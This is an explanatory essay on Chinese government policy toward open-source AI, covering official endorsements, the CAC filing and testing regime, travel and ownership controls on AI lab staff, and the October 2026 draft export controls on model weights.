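# Chinese government policy on open-source AI and state control of leading AI labs

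## What has the Chinese government said in favour of open-source AI?

China's government has endorsed open-source artificial intelligence in its main policy documents since 2025, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish many of their strongest models for anyone to download. The government also licenses AI services in China, and in October 2026 it drafted export controls on AI technology. The companies' freedom to keep publishing depends in part on the government's promises, which are rather vague.

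A trained AI model is, in practice, a file of weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. A company can keep this file on its own servers and sell access to the model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best models, or it can post the file on the internet, which makes the model *open-weight*. Anyone with enough computing power can then use the model for any purpose, including cyberattacks, as the China scholar Graham Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Users can also retrain the model to remove the developer's safeguards. A company that finds a fault in a hosted service can repair it or switch the service off, but it cannot recall weights it has published. Governments cannot recall them either, so a restriction is of little use unless it comes before publication.

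Chinese officials seldom speak of open weights. They use the term *kaiyuan*, "open source", which in software means publishing code for others to read, change and pass on. In AI policy it covers open weights as well as shared tools, datasets and communities of developers. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a Chinese research report on the website of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, notes wide disagreement about the definition, even among specialists. Because the term is so broad, a government can do a good deal to support *kaiyuan* without any company publishing the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day).

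Such releases became a matter of state interest in January 2025, when DeepSeek, then a little-known start-up, published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Sobhan (2025) wrote in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* that R1 matched leading American systems although DeepSeek had less advanced chips. Webster thinks it showed that China was closer behind the United States than the world, and probably many Chinese officials, had supposed. Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) soon took DeepSeek as the starting point for a national programme in *Suggestions on building China's artificial intelligence open source innovation ecosystem*, published in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Later that year the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held its first study session on AI since 2018. There, Xi Jinping called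 for Chinese superiority in AI and for better domestic chips and software, but also for new laws and risk monitoring, according to a state-media summary translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

### Which documents bind whom

Chinese policy comes in several forms, and they differ a great deal in force.

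| Form | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Binds everyone and overrides regulations and rules |
| Administrative regulation | The State Council (the cabinet) | Binds everyone, within the limits of the laws |
| Ministry rule | Ministries and agencies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator | Binds companies and people in the field concerned |
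| Five-year plan | The Party proposes, the government drafts, the legislature approves | Sets priorities for officials; gives companies few direct duties |
| Opinions and action plans | The State Council or ministries | Instruct or steer lower officials; give companies no rights of their own |
| Leader's speech | Usually Xi or the premier | No legal force, great political weight |

The Chinese government's endorsements of open-source AI have come in plans, opinions and speeches. Even the five-year plan is a statement of intent. According to its preamble, it sets out the state's strategic aims, fixes the priorities of government work and guides the conduct of others (Hubei Daily, 2026). The UN Environment Programme's legal database classifies the plan as "Policy" (*Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan for National Economic and Social Development*).

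A statement's political weight can differ from its legal force. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, writes in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026) that a speech by Xi creates no legal duty, but people across the system will use its wording to advance their own aims, in anything from a fight between regulators to a grant application. An endorsement from top leaders can protect open releases for years without any rule behind it. It can also lose its effect quickly, because no legislature has to repeal it.

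### The endorsements of 2025 and early 2026

On 26 July 2025 Premier Li Qiang, who heads the State Council, opened the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), a China Daily article carried on the Shanghai government's website, quotes Li as saying that China "actively promotes open source development" and would work with other countries on software and hardware. Sobhan reports that Li also argued that more countries could benefit only through "openness, sharing and fairness in access to intelligence", an implicit criticism of American dominance. But Li counted "AI proliferation" among the dangers and said that society had yet to agree on how to balance development against security.

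On the same day, the conference adopted the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (official English text, Chinese Consulate in Düsseldorf, 2025). Its fifth point calls for building "cross-border open-source communities" and secure platforms for them. It also calls for developers to share technical documentation, including instructions for connecting one program to another, and for a compliance system and safety guidelines for open-source work. It ends with a call for "the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources". The plan does not define a sensitive resource, so a government could withhold a powerful model by calling it sensitive and still claim to be following the plan.

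The most detailed endorsement came a month later. The State Council adopted its opinions on the "Artificial Intelligence+" initiative (the AI Plus opinions) on 21 August 2025 and published them on 26 August as Document No. 11 of 2025. The opinions cover the spread of AI through the whole economy and set targets such as an adoption rate above 90 per cent for smart devices and AI agents by 2030. In the part on foreign relations, the State Council (2025) called AI an "international public good" and promised to push for AI technologies "to be open-source and accessible". Point 11 of the opinions contains the concrete measures.

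Officials are to support open-source AI communities, where developers pool their work, and help bring models, tools and datasets together there. They are also to set up ways to judge and reward contributions. The State Council suggested that universities count open-source contributions towards students' course credits and the professional recognition of staff. Other measures include supporting companies, universities and institutes that try out new ways of using open-source technology, and developing projects and programming tools with international influence.

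The State Council addressed all this to provincial governments and its own ministries, not to AI companies, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, has the coordinating role. Point 11 sets no budget, deadline or numerical target, and it encourages university credit but does not require it. In point 13, the State Council told the same officials to improve the security assessment and filing systems for AI.

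Officials then applied the opinions to manufacturing. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, which CSET has translated into English, sets the goal of a "globally leading open-source and open" ecosystem by 2027. It also sets targets of 1,000 industrial AI agents, 100 datasets and 500 typical uses. The open-source goal has no such figure, so officials have wide discretion over when to declare it met.

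The National People's Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026, according to the *China Bulletin* (2026) from USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. The plan ranks above the AI Plus opinions but adds little to them on open source. In Euclera's English translation, chapter 13 has one sentence on strengthening "the open-source ecosystem" and the mechanisms that support it. A box on the AI Plus initiative repeats, nearly word for word, the State Council's aim of building technology systems and communities open to the world. Chapter 14 covers plans to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessment.

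### From Shanghai to Wuzhen, July to November 2026

At the next World AI Conference, on 17 July 2026, the NDRC and other departments issued an action plan for international cooperation. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) lists eight areas, from data to ethics. In the open-source section of the full Chinese text, reposted by the financial news site Wallstreetcn as *国家发改委发布《人工智能合作发展行动计划》*, the departments pledged to promote the sharing of "general-purpose large models" (*tongyong da moxing*), basic algorithms and software components. They also offered to support other countries that adapt open models to local needs, and proposed writing compliance and safety rules for open source with them.

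DeepSeek and Moonshot publish general-purpose large models, so this phrase is closer to the disputed question than talk of communities is. It does not settle the question, since a country can share such models and still withhold the newest. China Daily's short English summary, *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), omits the phrase and gives the goal as an ecosystem that is "open, inclusive, secure, and well-governed".

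Xi gave the keynote that day, his first in person at the conference. The official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), contains four "observations". In the first, Xi urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In the second, he said AI must be "secure and controllable", with laws, technical monitoring and emergency response to keep it under human control. Near the end, he said that as AI advances, governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

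Six days later, the 21 economies of APEC, the Asia-Pacific forum that includes China and the United States, signed a statement in Chengdu. They backed open-source models built with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026).

Official praise for open source also continued after the draft export controls of October. The organisers of the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen included "Open Source and Openness" in the theme of their November meeting. Premier Li Qiang told the conference that China would "continue to pursue open innovation, promote technology transfer and knowledge sharing", as quoted in *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. It is unclear whether Li meant open source, because, as Sheehan notes, officials also use "openness" for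 trade and investment. Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit highlights China's open-source AI push* (2026) is more direct, describing open source as "a defining feature of China's AI development" and reporting more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese models worldwide.

### How much the texts promise

These documents encourage, support and promote open-source AI but contain few obligations. They don't require labs to publish their model weights, or give them a right to do so if an official objects. They also don't set a capability level below which release will remain unrestricted.

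The Chinese government has committed itself to an open-source ecosystem but has promised nothing about frontier weights. If Beijing decided tomorrow that the strongest new models must remain unpublished, universities could still grant credit, developers could still exchange tools and older models, and the ecosystem might still lead the world in 2027. The decision would be in tension only with the line about sharing general-purpose large models, and mainly if Beijing held back all of them.

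Still, the texts would make a reversal awkward. Beijing has invited developing countries to build on Chinese models, and many of their governments heard the invitation in person. In the July speech Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He was criticising Washington, but American officials could quote the phrase back at Beijing if China withheld a model on security grounds.

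### The dispute over Xi's speech

Foreign specialists had waited for Xi's July 2026 speech to learn whether China would retreat from open releases. Webster says some concluded from it that China would keep releasing models openly whatever the risk, but doesn't name them. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments by specialists, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China comes closest to this view. Schaefer found the line on open source notable because it came amid speculation that Chinese companies would soon have to stop open releases as models became more expensive to train and more dangerous to release. Schaefer thinks China "isn't ready to walk away from open source just yet", because the popularity of its models gives it a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology.

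Webster rejects the idea that Xi doubled down. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017. Google researchers had released the paper behind today's large language models only days before, and the plan's drafters had no way to foresee its effect. They meant open-source development and technology sharing in general. Webster also stresses that Xi moved straight from openness to security and control in the speech. The Chinese government often makes this kind of pairing. Xi said in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security the precondition of development, and a 2023 regulation on generative AI commits the state to equal emphasis on both. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both open models and control, and has not decided how to balance them.

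The age of the phrase is the weaker part of this argument. Webster grants that the phrase now also refers to open weights, and an old phrase can carry new weight when a leader repeats it during a debate about whether he will drop it. The pairing with security is a stronger point, but that pairing is also an old formula, so by the same reasoning its presence in the speech is no sign of a coming crackdown.

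Sheehan, who calls his annotations a first draft, reads the line as restating the status quo, with no major shift in either direction. Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative had a very similar single line. The repetition is some evidence that China will not abandon openness in the immediate future. But Sheehan had expected more or stronger endorsements if the leadership were fully committed to open source, because open models are China's best selling point abroad and much of the speech was a sales pitch to foreign governments. Xi instead closed with an old saying that the wise adapt to changes. Sheehan takes this as a reservation, meaning that openness is the plan for now but may change if the technology does, though he admits he may be over-reading it.

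The reference to "loss of control" is also hard to interpret. Sheehan warns that in Chinese policy the phrase can mean an industrial system going wrong as well as an AI escaping human direction. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the DigiChina collection, knows of no earlier time when Xi applied the term specifically to AI, but she doubts that it shows a worry about systems pursuing goals their makers never intended. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a subtle but real change in stance, because Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks and Xi gave it a prominent place.

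Schaefer's prediction is similar to Webster's. Schaefer expects Xi's support for open source to come with tighter regulation, most likely more testing of what models can do before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release.

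## How does the state control AI services, lab staff and ownership?

China tests AI models before release only if a company plans to offer them to the Chinese public as a service. The company must first complete a CAC filing, a security assessment and registration with the internet regulator. These rules are public and fairly precise. The state's control over AI labs' staff and owners is harder to describe because much of the information comes from unnamed sources.

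### How a service gets its filing number

The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services in July 2023, and the rules took effect that August. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms, according to the English text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

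An earlier regulation defines the phrase broadly, as the lawyers Li Jiaying and Xu Rongyuan explain in *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题* (2025). The phrase covers forums, blogs, chat groups, short videos, live streams and any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or could move people to a particular activity. The maker of a chatbot open to everyone would have trouble arguing that its service isn't covered.

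Providers file twice, once for the algorithm and once for the generative AI service, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call "dual filing". The algorithm filing is mostly paperwork, which a company submits online within ten working days of starting the service. The service filing comes before launch and includes real tests.

The Guangzhou city government's filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the steps for a company to file a large model. The company first asks the provincial CAC office for a form. It then assesses its own model and compiles a dossier containing a security report, a user agreement, a privacy policy, its staff's rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also provides test accounts with and without its added content filter, so officials can see the model's unfiltered output.

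Provincial officials read the documents and test the model. If the application fails, the company revises the documents or the model and reapplies. If it passes, they send it to the national CAC, which repeats both checks. The CAC then issues a filing number or makes the company start over.

The Chinese term for filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record. According to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the legal scholar Angela Zhang treats the filing as registration, while Matt Sheehan regards it as a licence in effect. Zhang's description suits the algorithm filing, but Sheehan's fits the service filing better, because officials send applicants away to adjust their models, which they would not do if they were only keeping a register.

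### What officials test

The current benchmark is GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) provides the text in English. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, not compulsory, but its drafters wrote it to support the filing process, so a company that ignores it takes a considerable risk. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted it.

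The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of state power or harming the national image, and nine are forms of discrimination. The others range from breaches of copyright and privacy to unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The main tests are these:

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | At least 96 per cent acceptable |
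| Training data, checked by software | 10 per cent of each type | At least 98 per cent acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90 per cent free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions the model must answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5 per cent |

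Developers must also sample each data source before collecting from it, and must not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". They must keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, update it weekly, and refresh the question banks every month.

The questions a model must answer include many about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that avoids every question about China fails. The company has to train it to give acceptable answers, which is harder than training it to change the subject. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

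The five tests cover the content a model produces. The list of forbidden outputs includes "endangering national security" but has no separate item for dangerous skills, such as finding software flaws or designing a pathogen. A model could therefore do very well on all five tests and still be of great help to a hacker.

The tests can nonetheless affect weights that foreigners download. The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's direct output, before any filter, so a company has to put much of the political training into the weights. If it publishes the same weights, they include the effects of that training. Webster notes that Chinese models are released with some political discipline built in.

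The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) counted 1,245 filed generative AI services by 31 October 2026, 133 of them new in September and October, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to the research firm China Policy (2026). The CAC therefore approved 497 services in ten months, more than the 446 it approved in all of 2025. The totals cover only successful applicants, so they don't show how many companies failed or gave up.

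### Where the filing rules stop

The Interim Measures apply only to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China (Article 2). They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) reads this exemption as covering research and internal applications. Covington (2023), another law firm, is more cautious because the measures do not define "to the public" and regulators are likely to interpret it case by case.

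None of the articles in the Interim Measures deals with publishing weights. The Measures define a provider as someone who uses the technology to provide a service. A Chinese lab that uploads a model to Hugging Face, the American site where developers share models, has delivered a file that generates nothing until somebody runs it. On a plain reading, the lab has not provided a service, least of all to the mainland public, so it would need no CAC filing for the upload.

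A regulator who wanted to stop the lab could point to the words "other means", since the definition includes services provided "through programmable interfaces and other means". Chinese developers might also download the file. But this reading stretches the text considerably, and the steady flow of open releases suggests that the CAC has not tried it.

The exemption gives the labs less freedom than it might appear to, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot also run chat services in China, which the CAC can investigate or suspend whatever it thinks of the weights. *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), published by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, cites a September 2026 Gizmodo report that the CAC was examining DeepSeek and Moonshot over suspicions that they had passed users' requests to Anthropic's model, Claude. A lab with millions of Chinese users has strong reasons to listen if the CAC has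 a view on its next open release.

China Policy reports that the CAC's recurring "clear and bright" campaigns, which began as clean-ups of online content, now extend to open-source communities. The regulator can penalise Chinese sites that host models if they fail to verify users' identities or promptly remove problematic models. It has no such direct power over hosts in the United States.

A company that builds a Chinese app on open weights needs only a lighter registration with the local CAC office if the CAC has already approved the underlying model and the app calls it directly "through an API or other means". This registration does not require the security assessment report. The app must display the name and number of the model it uses. By the end of October 2026, 955 apps and features had registered this way.

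It is less clear whether an app must register or file when its maker has retrained the model. *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis of the registry data, groups fine-tuned open models with models trained from scratch, and unmodified local copies with apps that use another company's model. Under that grouping, a company that downloads DeepSeek's weights could register if it runs them unchanged but would have to file if it retrains them. The notices do not specify how much retraining triggers the filing requirement. Li and Xu conclude that a company currently needs to do neither if its use is purely internal.

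Officials enforce these duties, at least against small operators. Li and Xu report that in the first half of 2024, regulators in Chongqing ordered several websites to stop offering AI services that had not been assessed. They included a studio in one district that was reselling ChatGPT.

Courts also focus on the company that turns a model into a product. According to Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation*, the Hangzhou Internet Court found a platform liable in February 2025 for helping users infringe copyright in Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court held the platform to a higher duty of care because it had adapted an open image model for particular uses and made money from the results. The developer of the original model was not the defendant.

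### Passports and permission to travel

Reports of travel restrictions on AI researchers began in early 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1. At the end of February, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had warned leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers against traveling to the United States. The warning was, at least formally, advice rather than a general ban.

In March 2025, The Information reported, citing three unnamed sources, that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding their passports. This was reportedly because of fears that staff might leak trade secrets or state secrets. It remained unconfirmed how many employees were affected and whether the company or the state had given the order. A company may restrict its engineers' travel for fear of losing them to a rival, so if High-Flyer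 acted on its own, the restrictions would be weak evidence of government policy.

The state's role is much clearer in reports from 2026. On 26 May, Bloomberg reported, again citing unnamed sources, that leading AI staff at private companies including Alibaba now needed official approval before going abroad. Later summaries tend to merge this with the earlier report about DeepSeek staff passports. InternetUA, for example, dates the curbs at both companies to the beginning of 2026, though the DeepSeek report is from March 2025.

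Executives of state-owned companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some top academics have long faced such controls, as the Taiwanese site Newtalk notes in *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), its summary of a later Bloomberg report. Their extension to private companies is new. Most of China's best-known AI labs are private, and their engineers had been able to take a job or attend a conference abroad much as engineers elsewhere do.

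The State Council then published new regulations on exit and entry in July 2026, which came into force on 15 September. *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP story in The New Indian Express, called the restrictions sweeping. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) described them as a power to keep engineers, founders and specialists in the country.

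According to Newtalk's more specific account of the new regulations, officials may now stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if that person has broken the rules on export control or technology trade and the conduct may endanger China's industrial or technological security. This does not obviously cover an engineer who has broken no rule and wants to attend a conference in Vancouver. The approval system that Bloomberg described must therefore rest on some other authority, or on the fact that few people in China would refuse such a request from an official.

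On 28 September 2026, Bloomberg reported that officials had begun telling prominent founders and executives in AI and chips that their spouses and children also needed approval to travel, even for short trips. Its sources expected the list of people to grow. According to Newtalk's account of the same report, the measures do not stop all travel by those affected, and it is unclear whether they cover every restricted person's family. InternetUA says Bloomberg also saw a risk for Beijing that ambitious researchers may leave early in their careers, before they are important enough for anyone to stop them.

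### Who may own a Chinese AI company

The Information also reported in its March 2025 story, citing the same unnamed sources, that officials were screening potential investors in DeepSeek. This suggests how one lab deals with the state, but it is not evidence of a general rule.

The Manus case is much better documented. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or booking on a user's behalf. Its Chinese founders had moved the company to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. In April 2026 China's NDRC ordered Meta to unwind the purchase, despite the company's move.

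Manus had built its product largely on models that other companies had trained, so Meta was buying a team, its methods and a popular product. Beijing evidently thought these worth keeping, even without a frontier model.

In June 2026 the government followed the order with rules on overseas deals. InternetUA, summarising Bloomberg, reports that the Manus purchase had deepened officials' fears of losing technology and talent, and that Beijing then limited American investment in companies with "sensitive" technology. Founders who hope to sell to an American buyer now risk having the government undo the sale, as it has already done once.

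### Guarded know-how and free weights

Beijing guards the people who build AI models and the ownership of their companies, while the labs continue to give away the finished weights. This can be seen as one consistent policy. A foreign company can download a Chinese model and use it at once, but it can't learn from the weights how to train the next one. For that it would do better to hire the engineers or buy the firm, and Beijing has been closing off both options.

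Open weights can also serve the state's security goals. The Jamestown Foundation argues that having the weights lets Chinese government, financial and military users run models offline on classified data, with no foreign provider able to cut them off. But a Chinese ministry could get the same benefit from weights that a lab shared only within China, so this argument better explains why Beijing wants access to the weights than why it lets labs release them to everyone.

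DeepSeek also releases some of its know-how along with its weights, in technical papers that explain in some detail how it trained its models. Foreign engineers can learn from these papers without meeting anyone from the company, so holding an engineer's passport does not keep the published methods in China. The travel controls make more sense as protection for what the labs have not published, such as failed experiments, unreleased work and the practical judgement of experienced staff.

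Beijing has not adopted the division as policy in any public document. Different agencies introduced the measures to address different concerns. The CAC wrote its rules in 2023 to control chatbot output to the Chinese public, well before R1 made open weights a matter of state interest. The NDRC was responding to a particular sale. Officials had not yet decided what to do about weights, so the resulting division was not a strategy.

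Webster points out that the government could stop open releases, by law or other means, and infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in recent models such as DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. This is reasonable, though it assumes that someone in authority weighed each release. The government may also have allowed the releases because nobody had the job of deciding.

On balance, the measures are compatible, but the policy is not settled, because they are compatible only as long as officials think a rival gains less from a model's weights than from the people who made it. A single model could change that judgement if it were powerful enough. The draft export controls of October 2026 cover some weights as well as technical know-how, which suggests that at least one ministry no longer takes that judgement for granted.

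## Has Beijing moved to restrict the release of model weights?

Beijing has moved to regulate the release of model weights, but not to stop it. In October 2026, after several months of mostly private discussion, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on the strongest Chinese models. If the ministries adopt the draft, a company that publishes such a model will probably need an export licence, which officials say they will grant routinely.

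### The proposals and talks of May to July 2026

In May 2026, Chinese legal experts held a roundtable on regulating open-source AI, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. The participants proposed three tiers, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Developers of basic open-source tools would only need to make a simple filing, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models unpublished or limit them to use within China.

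For an open-weight model, those last two options have much the same effect, because a company cannot keep a freely downloadable file inside one country. The proposal had no legal force. Appearing in the court's journal gave it some prominence, but MOFCOM and the science ministry, not the courts, decide what goes into the export catalogue, China's list of technologies that companies are banned from exporting or need a licence to export.

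In early July Reuters reported that officials had met leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, over the previous month to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and officials from the National Development and Reform Commission attended. The report relies entirely on three unnamed sources, and neither the government bodies nor the companies answered Reuters' questions.

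Two of the three sources said the talks covered both closed models and more open ones. Two also said officials were still discussing the scope of any limits, which might apply only to future models. Only one source mentioned a plan to treat leaks or theft of AI technology as offences under national security law, or new limits on who may fund AI start-ups. Reuters could not find out how a restriction on foreign access would work.

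The Financial Times then reported one possible design, in which Beijing would curb downloads of weights but still let foreigners use the models through the companies' own servers. By 22 July, *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, had listed model weights, training data and chip designs among the things Beijing might control.

Commentators disagreed about how significant these reports were. The consultancy Trivium China introduced a podcast episode on the talks by describing Beijing as already moving to restrict its open models abroad. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* was more cautious, rightly so on the evidence available in July. It noted that no regulation had been published and that there were only reported meetings and one unofficial proposal. It advised businesses to keep a backup for any Chinese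 open model they relied on, and expected the first real signal to come from how the labs released their next models.

When MOFCOM published its draft in October, its spokesperson said that the two ministries had consulted research institutes, industry bodies and major companies beforehand. That statement makes it likely that the reported meetings took place, but it doesn't confirm what officials proposed at them.

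### What the October draft covers

The export catalogue predates the AI boom, and the ministries have revised it several times since 2001. It runs alongside a separate system for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *AI 企业出海（三）*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun, that regulators began in 2025, before the draft, to look beyond changes of ownership and consider whether a technology has in substance left China.

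On 16 October 2026 the two ministries issued Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the catalogue. According to MOFCOM (商务部, 2026), the draft would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. It would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

The technical limits are in an annex. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, sets out the ones for large models. The core technology of a model is restricted if the model meets any one of these tests:

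1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic sums a computer performs.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.
3. Its capability is at the world's leading level, meaning a place in the top ten.

The broad phrase "core technology" must include the weights. MOFCOM's published answers to reporters treat local deployment of a restricted model abroad as a technology export, and nobody can run a model locally without its weights.

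Separate rules depend on a model's training data, regardless of its size. The ministries would prohibit the export of models that provide services after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive class of state data, and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", the class below it. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes a researcher who says that the prohibited category includes "core large models". This can be confusing because, in Rong's account of the annex, the prohibition depends on the training data, so a company does not fall under it merely by building a very strong model.

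The entries on agents are more technical. Rong reports that an agent's planning technology is restricted if it can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps with set levels of accuracy. Other entries cover coordinating at least 60 agents at once and reliably using at least 200 outside tools. The ministries would prohibit exports of high-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

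Two further entries concern hacking. The ministries would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities. A strong general-purpose model can help with both, even if its developer didn't build it for these purposes. If officials applied the first entry to such a model, the developer could not export it at all. They probably intend the entry to cover only specialised tools, since a broader reading would make most of the rules on large models redundant.

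### A worked example

An imaginary model can illustrate the tests. It has 1 trillion parameters, and its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Like many large models, it uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 50 billion.

Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how the weights should change. The total is therefore:

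6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

This is 9 per cent of the threshold. A model with the same number of active parameters would have to be trained on about 330 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶. The model also has half the parameters needed to meet the size test. But if it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world, it is restricted anyway.

Now suppose the developer doubles both the total and the active parameters and uses the same data. The compute rises to 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, still only 18 per cent of the threshold, but the model has 2 trillion parameters and meets the size test. For models that use a small share of their parameters at a time, the size test therefore matters long before the compute test does. (The estimate leaves out any later training by trial and error, which can add a good deal.)

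The ranking test is the hardest to apply. Developers know a model's size and can estimate its compute before release, but most outside comparisons come afterwards, and leaderboards rank models differently. A model can also drop out of the top ten because rivals have improved. MOFCOM's spokesperson called the scope of the controls "precise and limited", which describes the size and compute tests better than the ranking test.

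### Which current models meet the tests

Several leading Chinese models meet at least one test. In the table below, the parameter counts for Qwen and Kimi come from *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an August 2026 article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, and the other entries follow Rong.

| Model (company) | Parameters | Test met | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 3.5 trillion | Size | Open version already public, so outside the controls |
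| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | Size | Open version already public, so outside the controls |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion | Size | Closed, so restricted |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 1.6 trillion | Top-ten ranking | Weights already public, so outside the controls |

The ranking test catches DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is too small to meet the size test. Three of the four models fall outside the controls only because their developers have already published them. MOFCOM's spokesperson said most AI technology would remain freely exportable, which may well be true if every technology is counted equally. But the models foreign developers most want to download are the most likely to meet a test, and each successor to these three would probably meet one too.

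### What the open-source clause promises

The ministries treat technology that is already public differently from technology that a company is about to publish. The announcement exempts from control any AI technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open-sourcing, academic papers or other means. "Public domain" here means openly available, not free of copyright; DeepSeek, for example, still holds the copyright in V4-Pro, which it released under the permissive MIT licence. For new releases, the spokesperson listed open-sourcing AI technology among the "technology exports" that qualify for automatic licences and similar conveniences, which would "basically" allow a company to export as soon as it files a report.

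The answers also cover other ways of offering a model abroad:

| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers access through an API, app, website or online software service | Not an export of the model's technology |
| Installs a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not an export of the model's technology |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
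| Installs the full model on a foreign customer's servers | Export, which needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Leaves already published weights online | Outside the controls |

The row on a foreign customer's servers is inferred from the spokesperson's statement that local deployment abroad is controlled and that lower-risk cases, such as a company's own cloud, are offered automatic licences. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers, so the customer never receives the weights.

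It is reasonable to infer that the state could therefore refuse the first release of a restricted model, although the official texts do not say so outright. The spokesperson described open-sourcing as a kind of export and offered it an easier licence, which would be pointless if it needed no licence at all. On this reading of the draft, a lab that wanted to publish the next Kimi or DeepSeek model would first have to report to MOFCOM and obtain the licence.

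An automatic licence is far from a ban, because officials grant it routinely. Still, the word "basically" leaves them some room to make exceptions. The ministries could also end automatic licensing by revising the catalogue, without a new law. The spokesperson said they would keep adjusting the catalogue, but gave only the removal of outdated technology as an example. If automatic licensing ended, the exclusion for public technology would not cover a lab's new weights, because they would not yet be public.

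The automatic licence does not cover prohibited technology either. Companies may not export such technology at all, so a lab could not publish a model that officials had classed as prohibited, for example because of its training data.

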